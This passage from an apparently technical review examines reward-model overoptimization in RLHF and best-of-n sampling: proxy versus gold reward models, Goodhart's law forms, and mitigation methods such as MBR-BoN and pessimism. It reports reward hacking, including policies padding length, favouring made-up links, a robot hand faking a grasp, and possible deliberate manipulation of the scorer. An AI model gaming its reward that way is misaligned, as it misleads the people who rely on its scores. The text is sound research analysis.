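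In practice, the allowed KL divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization. However, the theory doesn't explain why gold scores fall after the peak, because it assumes an ideal proxy that real proxies fall short of. The ideal proxy scores each response at its expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimizing harder against it could never lower the average gold score.

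To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as gold and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold gain each proxy reached under best-of-n. They also tried exponential tilting, which weights each sampled response by e raised to a multiple of its proxy score. This approximates the ideal outcome of RL with a KL penalty without training a policy.

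In some settings, they added noise by sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The formula makes errors most likely when the two gold scores are close, whereas Coste and colleagues had flipped labels regardless of how far apart the scores were.

For each setting, the team fitted four straight lines, each relating the peak gains of ten proxies to a different function of M. The table gives the R² of each line for five of the ten settings. R² is the share of the variation in peak gain that the line explains.

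| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With clean labels, √log M predicted the results of the two larger proxies significantly better. With noisy labels, log M fitted about as well, and slightly better for the 0.6B proxy. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because √log M, plotted against log M, deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise.

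The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts. Because the intercept and slope of each line were fitted freely, the fits support the shape of the curve but don't test the size of the limit or measure p. The gold scores were also skewed towards low values, rather than normally distributed, in all four prompts the team examined.

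### Retraining the proxy as the policy changes

Developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict how much this should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is:

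gold gain = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold gain. In the earlier RL example, splitting the 4.5 units of distance into four rounds would raise the gain from 0.9 to 2.1. Each extra round adds less than the last, because log k rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

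In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining the proxy over four rounds. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 million and 160 million, and a policy with 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

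Retraining the proxy helped considerably, although some overoptimization remained. In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept positive scores even at high KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvement slowed after about three rounds. A logarithmic benefit would slow in the same way, so this part of the prediction looks right.

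The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimized in an early round did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement but did not catch up with full restarts.

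This casts some doubt on the prediction, since distances add up only if each round continues from the last. But Wolf and colleagues did not test the prediction under the conditions it assumes. The formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, so the proxy is replaced sooner, whereas they ran PPO at full length in every round, which gave the policy time to overoptimize before the first replacement. They also suggest that long training had left the policy's responses too similar for it to keep improving.

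The assumption that a and b stay constant is also doubtful. The first proxy learned from only 1,000 comparisons, which is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found with different models. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and by the fourth round this had quadrupled the training data, so some of the benefit of retraining came from having more data. More data can't explain all of the benefit, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy. Comparisons between the current policy's responses seem to be more useful than the same number of older ones.

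### What gold labels leave out

Gold-labelled proxies are well suited to studying errors that come from too little data, too small a proxy or noisy labels, because researchers can set each of these directly. These settings affect whether overoptimization appears, so researchers need to choose them carefully. When Dubois and colleagues flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of their simulated labels, best-of-n overoptimized only at 25% and 35%. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with clean labels, but most of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model, and they used much larger values of n. With a large proxy, clean labels and moderate n, a test may show no decline in gold score, and researchers could wrongly conclude that heavy optimization is safe.

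The main limitation is that the proxy learns from exactly the standard that later judges it. The proxy's total error has two parts:

proxy score − true quality = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

A gold-labelled test measures only the proxy's error in predicting its labels. With enough data and a large enough proxy, that error can shrink towards zero, while any error in the labels themselves stays the same. Human labels have systematic errors, and collecting more of them only teaches the proxy those errors more accurately. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements would have given the trick a high score.

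Response length is a more ordinary example. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, both human and simulated annotators preferred the longer response more than 60% of the time, and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570. The simulated annotators supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so any undeserved credit they gave for length counted as a real gain, and this kind of test can't show how much of the gain was deserved.

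Gold-labelled tests therefore probably exaggerate the value of anything that brings the proxy closer to its labels, such as larger datasets, larger proxies and repeated retraining. Wolf and colleagues showed that retraining brings a proxy closer to the gold model, but people's opinion of the resulting policies might have improved much less. The same applies to combining several proxies, as Coste and colleagues do. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between proxies, but not a bias that all of them learned from the same labels.

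## What changes when the proxy is trained on other data than the gold model?

A separately trained proxy learns from labels that did not come from the gold model, so the two models can reward different things. More training data helps the proxy fit its labels better, but may not make it agree more with the gold model. Developers face the same problem, because the people who label their data are rarely the people who will use the finished model.

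### Splitting one dataset in half

The smallest difference in training data comes from training both models on different comparisons made by the same group of people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) split Anthropic's human comparisons of chatbot responses in half and trained separate reward models on each half. A reward model from one half supplied the reward for RL, while reward models from the other half only scored the policy, like a test set in machine learning. The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

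In every run, the scores from the training and test reward models agreed closely at first, but the test scores later became lower than the training scores. Training was robust up to about 150,000 samples, after which the training reward model overstated the improvement. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the policies with smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52B test model.

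To compare the scores, Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This gives the scores a common zero point but not a common scale. The gains looked steeper under larger test models, which the team took as a sign that larger models are better at telling policies apart, but some of the steepness may come from differences in scale.

The test can find errors that a reward model picked up from its own half of the data, but not errors that both halves contain. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, so a reward model trained on either half could learn to favor made-up links, and those links would raise the test score. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. They also capped responses at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, which left the policies little room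 to exploit a preference for long answers.

It helps to divide the difference between the two scores into three parts. Let h_P be the score that the proxy's labellers would give a response and h_G the score that the gold model's labellers would give it, all on a common scale:

proxy − gold = (proxy − h_P) + (h_P − h_G) + (h_G − gold)

The first bracket is the proxy's error in learning its own labels, and the last comes from the gold model's error. The middle bracket is the difference between the standards used to label the two datasets. It is zero in the split-data test, where the same labellers produced both halves, and it can be large when the labels come from different sources.

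Reward models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen language model and one training set. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Some of this spread is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses.

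### Measuring agreement with rank correlation

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) used proxy and gold reward models from different sources. The proxies were three public models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, and the gold model was Eurus, a public 7B reward model that scored well on benchmarks. According to *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024), SHP-XL was trained on Reddit users' replies and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. OASST was trained on four datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summaries.

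Jinnai and colleagues measured how similarly two models rank responses with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. To calculate it, researchers rank the n responses to a prompt under each model and take the difference d between each response's two ranks. If there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier four-response example, the proxy ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the gold ranks are 1, 3, 4 and 2. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.40.

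Jinnai and colleagues calculated ρ separately for each of 805 instructions, using 128 responses to each, and averaged the results. Pooling the responses to all the instructions would give a misleading correlation for best-of-n. If both models give high scores to every response to an easy instruction and low scores to every response to a hard one, the pooled correlation will be high even if the models disagree about which response to each instruction is best.

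The table shows some of their results. PairRM, another public model, compares two responses directly. The last column gives the share of response pairs that the two models would order the same way if their scores followed a joint normal distribution.

| Pair of models | Average ρ | Implied pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large and Eurus | 0.32 | 61% |
| SHP-XL and Eurus | 0.39 | 63% |
| OASST and Eurus | 0.40 | 64% |
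| SHP-Large and SHP-XL | 0.66 | 74% |
| SHP-Large and OASST | 0.29 | 60% |
| SHP-Large and PairRM | 0.20 | 57% |

These numbers are low, but human labels are not much more consistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. A weakly correlated proxy can still be useful, since under the same normal assumption, best-of-128 with a ρ of 0.40 would raise the gold score by about 1.1 standard deviations.

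A low correlation doesn't explain why two models disagree. In a further experiment, Jinnai and colleagues trained a 2.8B gold model on all 9,600 comparisons in the AlpacaFarm training set and 1B proxies on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of them. The labels all came from a single source, yet the proxies' correlations with the gold model were only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36, respectively. Even the highest was slightly below the correlation between OASST and Eurus, which came from different projects with different data.

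### Regularized best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n may select a very unusual response if its proxy score is high enough. The method that Jinnai and colleagues tested, called MBR-BoN, adds a bonus for resembling the other samples:

score(y) = r(x, y) + β × (average similarity of y to the N sampled responses)

Similarity was measured with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The method is ordinary best-of-n when β is zero, but with a very large β it ignores the proxy and returns the most typical response, which is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Suppose response A has a proxy score of 2.0 and an average similarity of 0.5, while B has 1.8 and 0.8. A wins by 2.25 to 2.20 when β is 0.5, but B wins by 2.6 to 2.5 when β is 1.

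The bonus serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. Jinnai and colleagues also tried penalizing responses that the reference policy found improbable, but this hardly improved on best-of-n. Probability is a poor measure of closeness here because even a trivial change, such as writing "I'll" instead of "I will", produces a different sequence.

On AlpacaFarm instructions and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, MBR-BoN earned higher Eurus scores than best-of-n in most settings and, as expected, lower proxy scores. The team also used MBR-BoN to select the preferred responses for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without RL. With OASST as the proxy, policies trained on these pairs scored higher under Eurus than those trained on pairs from best-of-n. GPT-4o's judgements on 300 prompts per dataset also favored MBR-BoN overall.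 They agreed with Eurus about 71% of the time for AlpacaFarm and 75% for Anthropic's data.

An appendix reports experiments in which SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST each served as the proxy, with the remaining models, including PairRM, as gold. MBR-BoN beat best-of-n for every pair except those in which the proxy and gold model were highly correlated, such as SHP-Large and SHP-XL. For that pair the best β was close to zero, so MBR-BoN offered little improvement. With SHP-Large as the proxy and OASST or PairRM as gold, the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

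However, the strength of the correlation can't be the whole explanation. MBR-BoN improved on best-of-n with OASST and Eurus, where the correlation was 0.40. It only matched best-of-n with the 1B proxy trained on 4,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons, although the correlation was lower, at 0.36. The benefit of regularization seems to depend on how the models disagree as well as how much.

### Tuning with gold scores

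The method needs a value for β, and Jinnai and colleagues chose it with the gold model. For each pair of proxy and gold model, they tried 23 values between 0.000001 and 20 on 1,000 development instructions. They kept the value that gave the highest gold score with 128 responses. These are the values they used with Eurus as gold:

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
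| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

SHP-XL and OASST correlate almost equally well with Eurus on AlpacaFarm, but their β values differ by a factor of 40. Much of this difference may come from the scale of their scores, because a proxy whose scores are more spread out needs a larger β. OASST's β is also the largest value tested, so its best value may be higher. Scale is less likely to explain why SHP-Large's β rises from 0.05 on helpfulness to 2 on harmlessness. A more natural explanation is that SHP-Large was trained to reward helpful answers, which makes its scores a worse guide to harmlessness.

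Tuning β with the gold scores gives MBR-BoN an advantage, because best-of-n had no setting chosen this way. Since β = 0 is ordinary best-of-n, a tuned MBR-BoN can hardly do worse than it on the development instructions. The results on new instructions show that a well-chosen β also works on other prompts under the same gold model, but not that a developer without gold scores would find it. A fairer comparison would also have used the gold scores to choose n for best-of-n, the equivalent of early stopping.

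Two findings are reasons not to dismiss the result. On AlpacaFarm, MBR-BoN beat best-of-n over a wide range of β, so the choice of β didn't have to be exact. Ten development instructions were also enough to pick a β that beat best-of-n. With 23 candidate values, that leaves at most 230 selected responses, few enough for people to rate by hand, although their ratings would be noisier than a gold model's scores.

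### A proxy without preference labels

Kim and Seo built a proxy that uses no preference labels. They calculated the reward from a few simple features, trained policies on it with PPO, and checked whether scores from StarlingRM, a 34B gold model, also rose. The advantage is that researchers know exactly what the proxy rewards.

For open-ended questions, the reward is the product of three features. The first is length, which is the number of words divided by 100. The second is the share of three-word sequences in the response that are distinct, which penalizes repetition. The third is relevance, measured by comparing embeddings of the question and the response. A 200-word response with 90% distinct sequences and a relevance of 0.8 therefore earns 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. For questions with a fixed answer, the full version of the reward replaces length and relevance with similarity to a reference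 answer.

Kim and Seo scored the policy every 500 steps, up to 5,000, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the average proxy and gold scores across these checkpoints.

| Proxy | Policy trained on Anthropic's data | Policy trained on AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full version | 0.99 | 0.97 |

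With length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy score kept rising. With the full version, both scores rose almost throughout. These correlations across checkpoints aren't comparable with the 0.32 to 0.40 that Jinnai and colleagues report, which measure how similarly two models rank responses to the same prompt. A correlation of 0.99 across checkpoints means that the two average scores moved in the same direction, and it would be just as high if the gold gain were tiny.

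Policies trained on the simple proxies did much better than the proxies' accuracy would suggest. On RewardBench, the product of all three features picked the better response in only 45% of pairs, which is below chance. The full version was right in 60% of pairs, and UltraRM, a 13B reward model trained on preference data, in 71%. Yet on AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4 as judge, the policy trained on the full version had a win rate of 37%, compared with 34% for the policy trained on UltraRM. On Anthropic's data, the UltraRM policy had the higher win rate, 28% to 23%.

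Length, relevance and lack of repetition may account for much of what makes an answer good, or StarlingRM may reward these surface features too heavily. Kim and Seo's results give some support to the second reading. Training directly on StarlingRM raised the GPT-4 win rate from 23% to 44%, but overlap with reference answers on a set of conventional language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. Part of that fall probably occurred because longer answers overlap less with short references. The full transparent proxy left the overlap unchanged, so the gold model rewarded a particular kind of quality. Kim and Seo also added features to the proxy step by step until the gold score rose reliably, so the gold model influenced the proxy's design even though it supplied no labels.

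### How far public reward models agree

Public reward models often agree only weakly, and how much they agree depends heavily on the responses being compared. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten of these models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The correlations between models' scores were all positive but varied widely. Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different kinds of words, with "love" and "wonder" near the top for one and "freedom" for the other. Models built on the same pretrained network tended to agree more. One-word answers are an unusual test, so these results may overstate how much the models disagree about ordinary responses.

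*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) compared five public reward models, including OASST, with its own reward, which sums scores on 89 written criteria. On prompts that test both helpfulness and harmlessness, one version of this reward had Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with the public models when the responses came from Gemma or Qwen, but only 0.37 to 0.50 when they came from GPT-OSS. Agreement was also lower on other tasks. The responses were deliberately varied, from outright refusals to unsafe answers, so they are much easier to rank than 128 similar samples from one policy. A correlation measured on such a varied set would overstate how closely a proxy agrees with the gold model when it selects among ordinary samples.

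Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better alignment, since reward models trained on human preferences can share a bias towards flattery. Shared training data can hide such biases, and a proxy may share data with the gold model even if the gold model didn't provide its labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, the proxies were trained on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, and the gold model's name indicates that it was trained on the same dataset. The conventional proxy had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores, so the test exposed a difference between the proxies. But the test is closer to the split-data test than to one with an independent standard.

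### Proxy error or a different standard?

The main argument for training the proxy and gold models on different data is that this is closer to deployment, where a developer's proxy reflects the habits of a particular group of labellers. If a method raises the score given by a gold model trained on other data, the gain is less likely to depend on those habits. Researchers can also avoid training either model by taking both from public collections.

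The main argument against training the proxy on different data from the gold model is that a low gold gain is ambiguous. The proxy may have made mistakes by its own labellers' standard, or the two groups of labellers may have wanted different things. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would give a refusal a low score, while one trained only on harmlessness could give it a high score, and each score would be correct by the labels that model was trained on.

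Preferences also differ within a single dataset. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a small group of reward models with different preferences matched the split votes of human annotators better than any single model did. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, two reward models can rank the answers in opposite orders without either being mistaken. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores match human ratings less closely when the responses are of similar quality. Disagreements over nearly equal answers lower the correlation between proxy and gold, but have little effect on users.

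Jinnai and colleagues found that MBR-BoN beat best-of-n with SHP-Large as the proxy and OASST as the gold model, and also with the roles reversed. SHP-Large and OASST can't both be the true standard, so these results don't prove that MBR-BoN corrected a faulty proxy. The typical responses it favors may just be a good compromise between the two models' rankings. Such a compromise is useful to a developer who doesn't know what users want, but the same regularization would make responses worse if the proxy already matched the users' standard.

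To reduce the ambiguity, researchers can train a second proxy as a control, with the same size and the same responses but with labels from the gold model. If the control gives a much higher gold gain, the difference comes from the original proxy's labels rather than its size or the amount of data. Researchers still can't tell from this whether the original labels were careless or reflected another reasonable preference.

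Another option is to have the proxy and gold models apply the same written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge that supplies the training reward and the panel that supplies the reference reward also share the same prompts and the same formula for combining the criteria. The panel consists of three frontier models from different developers, and its judgement on each criterion is their unanimous verdict. A gap between the two rewards then comes from how the judges apply the criteria. This method works best for qualities that people can specify in advance, and it can't detect errors in the criteria themselves.

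Researchers can also examine where the proxy and gold models disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the response pairs on which two reward models disagree most and asks judges to choose the better response. Three language-model judges matched the human choice in 92.5% to 94.5% of cases. This high agreement between judges suggests that the largest disagreements usually have a right answer, so one of the two reward models is mostly just wrong. The gold model may be the one in error, though, and milder disagreements could still be matters of taste.

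## Why can more selection by the proxy lower the gold reward?

If a proxy agrees imperfectly with the gold model, the gold gain will be smaller than you would expect from the proxy's scores. Whether the gold score falls as selection gets stronger also depends on where the proxy makes its errors. A few errors among the responses it scores highest can be enough to lower the gold score.

### When proxy and gold scores are jointly normal

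The simplest model assumes that the proxy and gold scores of the reference policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. With both scores standardized, a response's gold score is r times its proxy score plus noise that averages zero at every proxy score. Best-of-n looks only at the proxy score, so the noise averages out:

gold gain = r × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. At n = 100, the gold gain is therefore 1.0 standard deviation if r is 0.4 and 2.0 if r is 0.8.

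The correlation also determines how often the proxy and gold rewards agree on which of two responses is better. For two responses to the same prompt, the differences in proxy score and gold score also have correlation r, and they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore doubles the gold gain but increases agreement only from 63% to 80%.

Since m(n) keeps rising, more selection always raises the gold score in this model if r is positive, but with diminishing returns.

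Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the proxy score as the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both are normal, the average gold score of responses with proxy score s is:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is expected to score 1.5 points above average on the gold model. The fraction equals r² for scores in raw points, which corresponds to a slope of r in standard deviations. The formula also holds approximately for other kinds of noise that stay within a narrow range. Under this formula, the average gold score rises with the proxy score, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must have caused the declines they measured.

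Real scores may be close to a normal distribution for most responses but depart from it at the top, where selection happens. Half of the responses that best-of-100 returns come from the top 0.7% of proxy scores.

### Rare errors with high proxy scores

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are bad but get the highest proxy scores, such as confident answers with an invented source that the proxy can't check. A random pair includes one of these responses only about 2% of the time, so they can reduce the proxy's accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. But best-of-n returns one of them whenever the n samples include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

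The table compares the normal model with a version that includes these errors. The correlation is 0.8 for ordinary responses, and each bad response has a gold score of −3.

| n | Chance of returning a bad response | Average gold score, normal model | Average gold score with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.01 | −1.17 |
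| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.59 | −3.00 |

The gold score peaks at n = 10 and has fallen below the reference policy's average by n = 50, although the proxy still orders about 78% of pairs correctly. A proxy with the same number of errors spread evenly over its scores would lower the gold score far less.

Researchers therefore need the average gold score at each proxy rank to predict a best-of-n curve. More selection helps if this average keeps rising through the highest rank, but if it falls near the top, heavy selection eventually picks responses with lower gold scores.

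### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues discuss the possible causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which divides Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

Regressional Goodhart is the noise effect described above. For example, a proxy's scores depend partly on its random seed, so the answer with the highest score probably got there partly by luck. This reduces the gain in gold reward but doesn't reverse it.

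In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look similar to regressional Goodhart in their data. Causal Goodhart should be a bigger problem for RL than for best-of-n. Best-of-n selects from the reference policy's own answers, where longer ones still tend to be more informative, whereas RL can teach the policy to pad.

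Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but a proxy that learned "longer is better" will also favor answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write overly long answers in other experiments, and they think extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline in their gold scores. That is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

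Best-of-n can have the same problem even though it only selects among responses sampled from the reference policy. If a type of response occurs once in 10,000 samples, a proxy's training set of 5,000 comparisons contains about one example of it, while best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one for each prompt.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, for example by adding text to influence the model that scores it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their GPT-3 policies and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable policies. Current models are more capable, so researchers testing them can't rule out manipulation for the same reason.

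### Can the gold score peak more than once?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about the shape of the gold curve. As n increases, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem mainly requires that the true reward be bounded and that increasing n shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, as best-of-n does. Despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout.

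These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 70th percentiles of proxy score and between the 98th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected reward rises from 0.22 at n = 1 to 0.28 at n = 2, falls to 0.20 at n = 8, rises to 0.81 at about n = 156 and then falls towards zero. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

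For best-of-n, the theorem does hold under the stronger condition that the average true reward, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. More generally, the best-of-n curve can't cross any level more often than this plot does. The condition is plausible for averages over hundreds of prompts, where the irregularities of individual prompts tend to cancel. It is less plausible for a single prompt, such as the riddle from Gao and colleagues, where the gold score of the selected answer fell and then recovered.

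Khalaf and colleagues use their theorem in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and finds the value of n at which the slope of the gold curve is zero. With g(u) as the average gold score at rank u, the condition is:

∫ g(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, integrated from u = 0 to u = 1

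The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n), which is 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. As n grows, responses above that rank become more likely and those below it become less likely. Where the gold score peaks, the effects of these two changes on it cancel. In the rare-error example, HedgeTune would return n = 10.

If the gold curve has several turning points, a search for a zero slope may stop at a trough or a lower peak. Calculating the whole curve and choosing its highest point avoids this problem. The same scores are enough to calculate the curve from ranks, as *WebGPT* did.

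HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks each of the n responses with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score), so it doesn't always pick the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest scores, where they made it fall as the true reward rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested small proxies trained on gold-labelled data, and tuning n or λ avoided the decline in true reward. If a proxy was misleading at every level of selection, the best setting was not to use it.

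All of this requires gold scores, as does tuning β in MBR-BoN, and the result applies only to the combination of policy, proxy and quality standard that the developer tested.

### Average error and coverage

A developer without gold scores might still know roughly how accurate the proxy is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what that accuracy guarantees. They measure the proxy's error by ε², the average squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's responses.

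They also need a measure, called coverage, of how often the reference policy writes good responses. They take a better target policy, calculate how many times as likely each of its responses is under the target policy as under the reference policy, and average this ratio over the target policy's responses. If the target policy picks at random from the best 5% of the reference policy's responses, each of these is 20 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the coverage coefficient C is 20. A larger C means good responses are harder to find.

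For true rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most a constant times:

C log(1/ε) / n + √(n ε²)

The term C log(1/ε)/n shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The term √(n ε²) grows because stronger selection favors responses that the proxy overrates. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so the proxy's average squared error on the selected responses is at most n ε².

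This worst case can come close to happening. If 1% of responses have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, and the proxy is otherwise exact, ε² is 0.01. At n = 100 the error term is 1, and the proxy overstates the selected response's reward by 0.63 on average. But a proxy that overrates every response by 0.1 also has an ε² of 0.01, and its errors are harmless because they don't change the ranking. The error term is the same for both proxies, so developers can't use ε² alone to choose n. Measuring ε² also requires the proxy and true rewards to be on the same scale, which training on comparisons doesn't provide.

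Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can be far from the best way to use a faulty proxy. Even with the ideal n, its worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each sampled response a weight of (proxy score − λ)/β, or zero if this is negative, with λ chosen so that the weights average 1. It then picks a response with probability roughly proportional to its weight. In the earlier four-response example, the proxy scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the gold scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. With β at 0.2, λ is 0.37, and the method picks the responses with probabilities of 0%, 4%, 29% and 67%. The expected gold score is 0.48, compared with 0.30 for best-of-4. With β at 0.05, only the top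 response has a positive weight, so the method picks the same response as best-of-4.

The maximum weight depends on β rather than on the number of samples so, unlike with best-of-n, drawing more responses doesn't keep increasing the chance of returning a rare error.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers, using correctness as the true reward. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a Mistral-7B reference policy. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

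| Proxy | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | 4.2 | −20.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 22.5 | 25.4 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Llama-RM | 58.3 | 57.3 | 133.1 | 129.6 |
| ArmoRM | 63.7 | 53.2 | 102.1 | 91.4 |

Pessimism prevented a large loss with OASST, the smallest proxy, but reduced the gain with ArmoRM, the largest. Most of the other differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 12 on MATH. As with MBR-BoN, the comparison favors the new method because the team tuned β but not n.

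The scores for one GSM8K problem suggest why ArmoRM didn't need the extra caution. ArmoRM scored a correct answer above every wrong one, so with a large enough n, selection would always return a correct answer. The worst-case theory is much too pessimistic for a proxy like this.

### Correlation under the reference policy

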